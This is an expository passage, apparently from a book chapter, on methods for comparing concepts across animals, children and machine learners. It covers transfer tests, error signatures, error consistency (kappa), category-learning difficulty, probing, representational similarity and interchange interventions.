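Allen and Hauser proposed an experiment on vervet monkeys that would test whether a concept is used beyond the situation in which it was learned, without any training by the experimenter. A mother who has watched a leopard carry off her infant later hears a recording of the infant's distress call. She learned about the death by sight and would have to use that knowledge in responding to a sound. The method is feasible because vervet mothers recognize their infants' calls and react to recordings as they do to real calls.

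If a vervet mother hears a recording of her dead infant's call and looks towards the speaker as usual, that would be no evidence of a concept of death. Ignoring the call would be the strongest evidence. Agitation could mean either that she is surprised or that she believes the infant is nearby. To decide between these, Allen and Hauser would compare her with a female who did not see the attack and knows only that the infant is gone. If the call startles the mother but not the other female, surprise becomes the better explanation. A mother who hears many calls that lead to nothing may gradually stop responding, so ignoring the call would count as evidence only if it began too soon to be explained this way. The most useful control would be to remove a live infant and see whether its mother searches, but they consider that unacceptable in the wild. Captive vervets are a poor substitute because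 keepers often take animals away and bring them back.

### Orbits without Newton

The second task for a trained model can involve the same physical system as the first. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws give the same orbits and can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits can also work out such quantities.

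The researchers trained the model on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the remaining points badly.

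In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and one made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The researchers also tested a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar examples. This method led to the correct law in all five samples, so the model's failure was not due to a shortage of examples.

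Vafa and colleagues also devised a general score, which they applied to the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The experimenters label each board 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and test it on others. If the model uses the board, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, whatever the labels, and often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. The experimenters repeat this with 100 sets of labels and score each tendency from 0, for no better than guessing, to 1.

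A transformer trained to predict moves chose legal ones 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a copy without that training. The trained model tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it had learned little more about the board than it needed to choose a legal move.

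However, the score does not measure everything that carried over. When the researchers trained both transformers to report which player had more pieces, the one that had learned to predict moves got 96% right and the other got 75%, so learning the game had helped with a new question about the board. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing it can use on other tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result partly to the encoding. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with random starting vectors, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise in training to stop errors from building up. A model given the previous 100 positions then represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.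 When they restricted the model to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's equations require, it represented the force almost perfectly.

The reply by Liu and colleagues shows that a transformer can compute force, given a suitable encoding and a short memory. It does not show that the model would use force in a new task, because they read force from the model's activations and did not repeat the adaptation test. The model with the longer memory, which learned Kepler's approach instead, predicted orbits better, so that approach was the better one to learn for the training task.

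### Definitions that do not carry over

Language models are already used for many tasks, so it is easy to find a second one to test. Mancoridis and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the orbit study, found that models often misapplied concepts they had just defined correctly. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own line did not rhyme.

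A model might fail in this way because it has a consistent but mistaken version of the concept, like the person who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables, or because it has no stable version at all. To find out which, the researchers asked each model for an example or a counterexample of a concept, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The two answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5, but less than 2% for o3-mini.

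In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Their grades were wrong or inconsistent in about 31% of cases. Claude 3.5 did best on this test and o3-mini did worse than average, so the two tests can't be measuring a single property. Mancoridis and colleagues treat 31% as a minimum rate of misunderstanding, since a grader can also overlook a bad answer. But a model may understand what a second cousin is and still miscount the generations, which would also raise the figure.

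The researchers considered two objections to their main result. The first is that a definition alone is too easy a test of understanding, even for a person. But when they also required several correct classifications, later success was only a little more likely. The second is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers answered this with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but scores from people would have been more convincing.

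A later paper, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), reports 69 falsified definitions that every model tested accepted. In 78 other cases, both models that reason at length before answering accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One such definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. The paper suggests that the reasoning models supplied the missing condition from what they already knew. If so, they made the mistake because they knew the concept, and a wrong answer is poor evidence that they lacked it.

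### A reversal test for the three learners

The letter task allows a small version of Vaughan's test. Suppose each learner answers all 676 pairs of capital letters correctly, giving +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". The experimenter reverses four labels, so that K K and R R become −1 while K R and R K become +1. The experimenter then trains each learner further on those four pairs alone and counts how many of its answers to the other 24 matching and 648 non-matching pairs have changed. The four new labels do not determine correct answers for the other pairs, so the pattern of changes shows which pairs the learner treats as belonging together.

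Further training of boosted trees adds new trees to correct the errors on the four pairs. With one number column per letter, the errors are −2 for K K and R R and +2 for the other two. Splitting on either column puts one −2 and one +2 on each side, so no split reduces the error and the model's predictions stay the same, even for the relabelled pairs.

Adding a third column with the distance between the letters makes a useful split possible. The column contains 0 for K K and R R and 7 for K R and R K, so the new tree splits at 3.5. If the constant that discourages large leaf values is 1, the leaves hold −4 ÷ 3 and 4 ÷ 3, or about −1.33 and 1.33. The score for every matching pair falls from 1 to −0.33, which changes the answer. The score for non-matching pairs at least four places apart rises from −1 to 0.33, which also changes the answer. But the score for the 144 pairs that are one to three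 places apart falls to −2.33, so the answer stays "different".

Adding trees shows what is easy to learn from the columns, not how the old trees stored the relation. The new tree depends on the old ones only through their errors on the four relabelled pairs. An old model that had memorized all 676 answers would have the same errors, get the same new tree and produce the same count, so the count is not evidence that these trees have a rough grasp of the relation.

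Fine-tuning a network does reuse what it has learned. If only the last layer changes, one training step alters the score of an untouched pair by:

change = step size × sum of (error on each relabelled pair × its similarity to the untouched pair)

The earlier transformer example used invented similarities of 3 between two matching pairs, 2 between two non-matching pairs and 1 between one of each. With a step size of 0.1, the score of M M changes by 0.1 × (−6 − 6 + 2 + 2) = −0.8, and the score of M P by 0.1 × (−2 − 2 + 4 + 4) = 0.4. If the relabelled pairs follow the same pattern, the network's answer changes after two steps for M M and after three for M P. In a network that had memorized the pairs, each pair would be similar mainly to itself, so the scores of pairs that weren't relabelled would hardly change. Training all the layers also changes the similarities, which makes the result harder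 to predict.

A rule learner normally starts its search again, and the outcome depends on what the experimenter gives it. If it gets only the four new examples and a relation for "not equal", it can find this rule:

yes(A,B) :- not_equal(A,B)

The answers for all the untouched pairs then follow at once. Without that relation, the system can only list K R and R K, and it answers "no" to everything else. If it also keeps the old examples, it has to treat the four changes as exceptions.

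| Learner and kind of further training | Matching pairs that follow, of 24 | Non-matching pairs that follow, of 648 |
|---|---|---|
| New trees, two number columns | 0 | 0 |
| New trees, with a distance column | 24 | 504 |
| Network with the similarities above, last layer only | 24 | 648 |
| Rule learner, four examples and "not equal" | 24 | 648 |
| Rule learner, four examples without "not equal" | 24 | 0 |
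| Rule learner, old examples kept and four changed | 0 | 0 |

Scores on the matching pairs alone would be misleading, because a learner that now answers "different" to everything gets all 24 right, as the rule learner does without "not equal". So the experimenter has to relabel pairs of both kinds.

A network could also pass by reversing the sign of its output, much as a monkey could do the opposite of whatever it remembered. To check for this, the experimenter can train another copy on randomly assigned labels until it knows them all, then retrain it with a few labels reversed. If its answers to the other pairs also reverse, the learner can reverse any set of answers, and the original result is no evidence that it used sameness. As with the pigeons that learned blue and white, the experimenter can also add two new answers, teach them with a few pairs, and see whether the network sorts the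 other pairs between them by the same relation.

The amount of further training also affects the result. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples in the Othello test from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for separating different boards rose from 0.36 to 0.85. An experimenter should therefore report the count at several stages of training and compare it with that of an untrained copy.

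### Is it fair to ask for a second task?

Vafa and colleagues test large pretrained models on new tasks because developers offer the models as a basis for such tasks. Nobody offers a set of decision trees that judges pairs of letters for that purpose. It has one output and no standard way of applying what it has learned to another question. Failing a second task is no reason to doubt its answers to the first, but anyone who claims that the trees and a transformer both use the same concept still has to test both on a second task.

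The experimenter can make the comparison fairer by freezing the models and using the same small program to apply each model's answers to the new task. To find duplicates in a list of ten symbols, for example, the program could give each model all 45 possible pairs. The trees, the transformer and the rule learner could then all attempt the task.

A model could fail on most lists while still using the same relation as before. If it is right on 95% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would get all 45 pairs in a list right only about 10% of the time. Success would be partly due to the program, which supplies the plan of comparing every pair. If a transformer learns to find duplicates from a few examples while the trees need the program, both systems can do the task, but only the transformer has extended its own use of the relation.

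## Comparing errors as well as scores

Many different processes can produce the same success, so a test that records only successes rules out few explanations. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) proposes that researchers look mainly for signatures, which are patterns of errors, biases or limits that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. The paper calls this signature testing, as opposed to success testing. Young and Wasserman's pigeons showed a signature when they treated two different icons as "same", an error that a bird judging variety would make.

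### Crows that ignored weight

Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, used a signature to study New Caledonian crows. Their apparatus was a box containing a platform held up by a magnet. The platform collapses and releases a piece of meat when something heavy lands on it. In an earlier experiment, crows that had learned to push the platform down with their beaks began to drop stones on it through a tube, without being trained to drop them. They may have understood that it takes force to collapse the platform, or learned only that something has to touch it.

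Both explanations predict that the crows will succeed with stones. But if some of the objects are too light to work, a bird that understands force should choose the heavy ones, while a bird that only wants contact should ignore weight.

Twelve wild-caught crows each pushed the platform 30 times. The experimenters then added the tube and laid out five blocks weighing 15 grams and five weighing 1 gram, in different colours. Only the heavy blocks worked. Just two birds dropped any blocks. One dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials, and the other dropped a single light block and gave up.

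The crows might have been unable to feel the difference in weight, or unable to resist the light blocks. To check, the experimenters trained the 11 birds that had not completed the task to drop a stone, then offered them the blocks again. This time the birds chose a heavy block first on 125 of 140 trials. Neilands and colleagues conclude that crows can invent stone dropping without attending to weight. The control is convincing, but the main result comes almost entirely from one bird.

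### How strongly a signature must separate explanations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a signature can be weakly or strongly diagnostic. One way to measure its strength is to divide the probability of the result under one explanation by its probability under a competing explanation.

Both crows dropped a light block first. If they ignored weight, the probability of this was ½ × ½ = 0.25. Suppose a bird that understands force would choose a light block as rarely as the trained birds did, 15 times in 140. The probability that both would do so is then about 0.011, so the result is about 22 times as likely if the crows ignored weight. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour contact by about 22 to 1.

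However, the trained birds may have chosen well because they had practised dropping things. If an untrained bird that understands force would still choose a light block 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or less than 3. There is no fixed threshold for a useful signature, but its ratio should stay well above 1 under any reasonable guess about what each explanation predicts. Researchers should write down those predictions as numbers before the test.

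Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the problem it addresses, which is that different processes can produce the same errors as well as the same successes. A signature is therefore evidence against only the alternative explanations that somebody has thought of.

### Measuring shared errors

To use a signature, a researcher has to work out what each explanation predicts, but error consistency needs no such predictions. It measures how much more often two learners fail on the same cases than their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with image networks. They adapted Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between people who rate the same items.

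For each case, the researcher records whether each learner was right. The learners agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they fail independently, the expected agreement is:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is then:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Two learners that are each 90% accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases by chance. Each makes ten errors on 100 cases, and κ depends on how many of those errors they share.

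| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 7 | 94% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains these values using a model in which one learner copies the other's result on some cases and acts independently on the rest. If both learners have the same accuracy, κ equals the share of cases copied. A κ of 0.67 therefore corresponds to copying on two-thirds of cases, although learners can reach that value without any copying.

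When the accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. Suppose one learner is 90% accurate and the other 70%. They agree most when the weaker learner gets wrong every case that the stronger one gets wrong, which gives 80% agreement. The expected agreement is 66%, so the highest possible κ is 0.14 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.41. A low κ between learners of unequal accuracy may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

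### Near-perfect learners and uncertain values

If both learners are perfect, the expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. If exactly one is perfect, κ is 0 whatever errors the other makes. A rule learner that has found same(A,A) gets every pair of letters right, so error consistency can't measure how closely it resembles another learner on that task.

The measure is also unstable when accuracy is just below 100%. If two learners each make one error in 100 cases, κ is 1 when they fail on the same case and −0.01, about what chance would produce, when they fail on different cases.

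Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for about 75% accuracy, staying below 90%, and using at least 1,000 trials. In a same/different test, where guessing gives 50%, 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. An experimenter could lower accuracy to this level by blurring the letters or adding noise to their codes. Stopping the training early would also lower the scores, but the experimenter would then be comparing half-trained learners.

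Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to calculate a 95% interval for κ. The researcher draws cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping both learners' results for each case, until the new set is as large as the original. The researcher then recalculates κ, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the κ values. With seven shared errors in 100 cases, the interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9. With the same proportions in 1,000 cases, it narrows to about 0.59 to 0.74.

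This interval reflects only the variation from the choice of cases, not differences between training runs. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but pairs of letters are not independent if K appears in dozens of them.

### People and image networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks trained to recognize objects in photographs. In one experiment, both classified 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50.

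CORnet-S was modelled on the primate visual system and led a ranking of brain-like networks, but its errors matched people's no better, with a κ of 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. The two networks therefore failed on mostly the same images despite their very different designs, and their errors were not much like people's.

The figure for pairs of people helps us interpret the other figures, because we should not expect a network to resemble a person more closely than another person does. For trained models, the equivalent baseline is the κ between two runs of the same learner.

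Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later study of 52 networks and confirmed that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. But the intervals for neighbouring networks in the ranking all overlapped. In Brain-Score, the ranking that CORnet-S once led, any of the nine networks just below the leader on this measure could have been second.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

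Researchers can also compare learners by which tasks they find hard. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an influential study of this kind. They used eight objects that varied in three ways, such as black or white, triangle or square, and small or large. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight to form a category. These reduce to six types if we ignore which feature plays which part.

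| Type | Example of a category | Order for people | Boosted trees | Conditions in the shortest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1st | First tree | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 2nd | Never | 4 |
| III | Small black objects and large triangles | 3rd to 5th | First tree | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: black, triangular, small | 3rd to 5th | First tree | 6 |
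| V | Black objects, but with the large white square in place of the large black one | 3rd to 5th | First tree | 7 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of: black, triangular, small | 6th | Never | 12 |

People found type I easiest, type II second easiest, types III, IV and V about equally hard, and type VI hardest. However, Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that the advantage of type II over type IV depends on the instructions and other details of the procedure.

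The predictions for trees follow from the algorithm. Suppose each tree can make up to three splits in a row, every split has to reduce the error, and all eight objects appear equally often. In types I, III, IV and V, at least one feature sorts six or more objects correctly, so the first tree can split on that feature first and then separate all the cases. In types II and VI, no first split reduces the error, so the tree makes no splits. The same happens with letters that are equally common in matching and non-matching pairs.

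Type II is a small version of the same/different task. If black and triangular are both coded 0, and white and square are both coded 1, the members are the objects whose first two codes match. People find this easier than most of the other types, but these trees cannot learn it at all.

For a rule learner that can test only one feature at a time, difficulty should depend on how many conditions the answer needs. The category in type II takes two rules with two conditions each:

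member(A) :- black(A), triangle(A)

member(A) :- white(A), square(A)

The resulting order of difficulty is close to the human one, except that type III ties with type II. The experimenter can change this order by supplying a relation for "the first two codes match", which makes type II as easy as type I.

A researcher would train a fresh copy of each learner on each of the 70 divisions and average the results within each type. The natural measures of difficulty are the number of trees for a tree-based learner, the number of passes through the data for a network, and the number of conditions or the search time for a rule learner. These have no common unit, so only the order of difficulty can be compared. Almost any learner that favours simple answers will learn type I easily and type VI with difficulty, so those two types are weak evidence, and the position of type II in the order distinguishes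 the learners much better.

### What recent studies find with the six types

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used type V with 207 people, who sorted drawings of bugs as good or bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers trained a small network for each person on that person's 240 trials, in the same order.

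Both people and networks tended to learn the simple rule first. People in the group that saw a constant mix of bugs got only 44% of the exceptions right at the start, which is worse than guessing, as expected if they were applying the rule to the exceptions. Training order also affected people and networks in similar ways. The table shows the share that had learned the rule and its exceptions by the final test.

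| Training order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Part of this resemblance is built in, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match average human accuracy. But they used the same settings for all three training orders, so it is better evidence that the orders rank the same way for people and networks. A preference for simple rules is still a weak signature, since many kinds of learner have one.

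Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used a transformer to predict people's answers on all the Shepard types. They scored each model by the log-likelihood of answers held out of training, where a value closer to zero is better. A transformer trained only on human answers scored −5,925. A Bayesian model, which weighs possible rules by their prior plausibility and their fit to the examples, scored −5,554. The best score, −5,261, came from a transformer that first learned to imitate the Bayesian model and then trained on human answers.

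A transformer can therefore reproduce much of the human pattern, but this one was trained to do so. To count as evidence of a shared way of learning, the pattern would have to appear in a transformer trained only on the categories.

### Children and networks with similar averages

*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged 5 to 7 with 20 training runs of a convolutional network. Each child learned six invented categories, defined by an object's size, shape or pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects, each pair for six seconds, and one, three or all six of the pairs were labelled. The child then picked out the category's members from 12 new objects.

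The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. In well-aligned pairs of a member and a non-member, the two objects differed only in the feature that determined membership, while in poorly aligned pairs they also differed in other ways.

Averaged over all 18 conditions, the children scored 84% and the networks 81%. Their averages for each feature were very different.

| Feature that defined the category | Children | Networks |
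|---|---|---|
| Size | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| Shape | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Pattern | 88.3% | 84.7% |

Comparing only the overall averages would have missed two differences between the children and the networks. Poor alignment lowered the children's average by about 20 points but hardly changed the networks'. Extra labels helped the networks overall but made no reliable difference to the children.

Differences in procedure make the children's and networks' absolute scores hard to compare. For unlabelled pairs, the children heard only "Look at these!", but the networks received a signal that said whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The networks also made 200 passes through the training data. The children were scored on how many of the six members they identified, so a child who accepted everything would have scored 100%, whereas the networks also lost points for accepting non-members.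 These differences are less likely to explain why size was hardest for the children and easiest for the networks.

### Errors inherited from next-word training

Errors can also reveal what a learner was originally trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues argued that language models should show the effects of being trained to predict the next word, even on tasks where word probabilities are irrelevant. One of their tests used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

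A program that shifted the letters would do equally well on both, so the difference is strong evidence that GPT-4 was doing something else. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since far more capable models have replaced GPT-4. A follow-up in 2024 found that OpenAI's o1 did much better but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

An experimenter can apply the same idea to a pretrained model on the letter task by comparing its errors on letter pairs that are common in English, such as T H, with its errors on rare pairs, such as Q X. A model that only checks whether the letters match should do equally well on both.

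### When shared errors mislead

Two learners may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard for everybody. Suppose a fifth of the letter pairs are so blurred that both learners have to guess, and both get all the others right. Each is 90% accurate. They agree on all the clear pairs and half the blurred ones, or 90% of the total, so κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. That is higher than the figure for pairs of people in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, but the learners need not share anything except an inability to read blurred letters. Calculating κ for the blurred pairs alone would give 0, showing that the learners' guesses agree no more often than chance.

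Shared training data is another possible cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

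Error consistency would miss part of this pattern, because it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. They likewise found, across more than 100 models, that mistakes became more similar as ability increased. A same/different test has only one wrong answer, so distinguishing between wrong answers matters less there.

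*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests that models also make similar mistakes in classifying texts because they have similar training data and procedures.

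The questions themselves can also lead systems to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question that all four models tested answered with D, although the official answer was B. In such cases, the answer key may be wrong.

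An experimenter who trains the learners can test some of these explanations. If two learners still share errors after training on separate sets of examples, the overlap does not come from seeing the same examples, although both sets may have the same bias. A simple program whose method is known, such as one that copies the answer from the most similar training pair, is also a useful comparison. If the program fails on the same pairs as the trees and the transformer, the shared errors are poor evidence that those two share a concept.

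### When different errors mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. To show that similar errors are not sufficient, they give the example of two sorting programs that always produce the same output but work differently. Calling similar errors necessary is too strong, because two copies of one program that each make occasional random errors would have a κ of about 0, although they follow the same steps.

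Learners that share a concept may also make different errors because they have different perceptual limits. Suppose two programs both answer "same" only when the letters they have identified match. One reads blurred print and often mistakes O for Q, so it wrongly answers "same" to O Q. The other hears the names of the letters and often mistakes B for D, so it wrongly answers "same" to B D. If each is 90% accurate and they never fail on the same pair, κ is −0.11, the lowest value possible at that accuracy, even though they differ in performance and not in competence.

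The experimenter can test whether the difference in errors comes from the input by giving both programs the same clean codes for the letters. If it does, the errors should disappear. If one learner cannot accept the other's input, the experimenter can imitate the other's limits instead, for example by replacing some of the Os with Qs before the second program receives them. If the second program then makes the first program's errors, the original difference came from the input. If the errors still differ when both learners receive equivalent information, and differ more than they do between two runs of the same learner, the case for different rules is much stronger.

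## Comparing what happens inside the learners

When two learners make different errors on equivalent input, they probably follow different rules, but a researcher still has to infer those rules. With a trained model, a researcher can get more direct evidence than Pfungst could get from Hans, by recording every step of the computation, changing one step, and seeing what happens to the answer.

A rule learner is the easiest to inspect, because its clauses are the program that produces the answers. Someone who reads same(A,A) knows how the learner will treat any pair. A single split in a decision tree is just as readable, but the model's answer is the sum of hundreds of trees, and the splits in a late tree may make little sense without the earlier ones. A neural network is harder still, because its activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers that researchers have to interpret.

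### What a probe can find

A researcher can look for sameness with a probe, the kind of simple classifier that recovered digits from the addition models' activations. The researcher runs the network on several hundred pairs of letters, records the activations in one layer, trains the probe on some of the pairs to predict whether the letters match, and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

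The result also depends on the probe. If the activations still identify both letters, a powerful probe can compare them itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a long dispute over how complex a probe should be. Researchers proposed checking how well a probe can memorize, or reporting its complexity along with its accuracy, but never agreed on a solution. A simple precaution is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If it does equally well there, the network's training did not create what the probe found.

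*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only whether the information is there. To test whether the system uses it, a researcher has to change the state. To look for misrepresentation, a researcher can examine the network's mistakes. If a network calls the pair O Q "same" and the state that normally registers a match is present, that state helps to explain the error.

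### Measuring similarity between networks

Researchers can use similarity measures to compare two networks without choosing a property to look for in advance. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, so most measures compare relations among items instead of matching neurons. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, the researcher gives both networks the same items, calculates the distance between each pair of items in each network, and compares the two tables of distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities instead.

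Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only which items are closest to each other, not how far apart they are. For each item, the researcher lists the k closest items in each network and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all items.

These scores need a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score if their layers are wide compared with the number of items. Chance overlap between neighbour lists depends only on k and the number of items n:

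expected overlap = k ÷ (n − 1)

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, two unrelated systems would share about 1% of their nearest neighbours by chance. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, especially for deeper networks, which have more pairs to choose from.

Their remedy is to shuffle the items in one network, so that its activation for one item is paired with the other network's activation for a different item, and then repeat the whole analysis. They do this many times, and the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed is then treated as zero. If that score is 0.25 and the unshuffled score is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

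Even a high corrected score may be unrelated to sameness. Two networks may both place K K close to K R because the pairs share a K. Their neighbour lists would then overlap heavily, even if neither network registers whether the letters match. A better test would be whether both networks place K K closer to R R than to K R.

Neither probes nor similarity measures apply directly to boosted trees, which have no layers of activations. A researcher could instead record which leaf a case reaches in each tree, and count two cases as similar if they often reach the same leaf. If the trees have one input column for each symbol in each position, the unseen pairs Q Q and Q Z reach the same leaf in every tree, so the measure correctly counts them as identical to the model. But a linear probe trained on these records would assign new values to the leaves, so it would show what could be predicted from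 the splits, not how the original model used them. A rule learner that has only same(A,A) treats all matching pairs identically, so a researcher cannot rank those pairs by similarity.

### Predictions as weighted sums of training examples

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a form that fits both boosted trees and neural networks. Both models start from an initial prediction and improve it in steps. For squared error, the prediction for a case is approximately:

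prediction = starting value + step size × sum over steps and training examples of (weight × remaining error)

The weight measures how much a training example influences the case at that step. In a tree that averages the errors in each leaf, an example that shares a leaf with the case gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of examples in that leaf, and all other examples get 0. In a network, the weight depends on how much the output for the case changes when a small change to the parameters alters the output for the example. The reversal test used a simple version of this calculation, in which only the last layer changed. Jeffares and colleagues recalculate the influence at every step, which lets them follow training in all the layers.

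Suppose two decision trees are trained on pairs of eight symbols, coded 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and are then given the new pair 5, 5. The first tree has a column for the difference between the codes and splits it at 1, so the new pair lands in a leaf with all eight matching training pairs, each of which gets a weight of 1/8. The second tree has a separate leaf for every training pair, so 5, 5 lands with 6, 6, which gets a weight of 1.

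Both trees answer "same", but their weights imply that they would respond differently to a mislabelled example. Suppose the starting value is 0, the step size is 1, and somebody had mislabelled 6, 6 as "different", or −1. If the splits stayed the same, the leaf in the first tree would average (7 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the answer would still be "same". The leaf in the second tree would become −1, and the answer would change to "different". Comparing weights can therefore show whether an answer depends on one similar example or on matching pairs in general.

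For a network, the sum is an approximation that works only if each training step is small. It was very accurate at low learning rates for a three-layer network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The method also requires extra calculations for every training and test example at every step, probably too many for very large models.

However unusual the new case is, tree weights of this kind always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, or slightly less with the penalty on large leaf values described earlier. Network weights have no such limits. In tests on housing data, the network's weights became more extreme as the share of unusual houses grew, and its accuracy fell faster than that of the trees. This fits Jeffares and colleagues' proposed explanation for why trees often do better than networks on irregular tables.

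The weights show how training shaped an answer, not the steps the trained model takes to produce it. They can also be compared only between models that learned from the same examples. A rule learner has no such weights, because its search accepts or rejects whole rules. The nearest equivalent is to remove training examples one at a time and see which answers change.

### Swapping an internal value

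Causal abstraction, which tests a proposed algorithm by changing the internal states that correspond to its steps, offers another way to compare different kinds of learner. The two-level version of the same/different task, in which the learner judges whether two pairs show the same relation, suits this method because it has natural steps. The psychologist David Premack introduced it in 1983. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites a 2001 review in which people and chimpanzees succeeded at it, while other primates and pigeons had not. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

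1. Decide whether the first pair is the same.
2. Decide whether the second pair is the same.
3. Answer "match" if the two results agree.

In the input AABC, only the first pair is the same, and in DEFF, only the second pair is, so the answer for both is "no match". A researcher can then run the system on AABC but replace its internal value for "first pair same" with the value from DEFF. Both pairs should now count as different, so the answer should change to "match". The system cannot get this answer by copying the output for either input, since both outputs are "no match".

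Researchers call AABC the base, DEFF the source and the swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it with many inputs and report how often the system gives the predicted answer. If the source is chosen at random, the first pairs in the base and the source will already have the same relation about half the time, and in those cases the swap should not change the answer. A swap that has no effect would therefore still score about 50%, so researchers should report results separately for the swaps that should change the answer.

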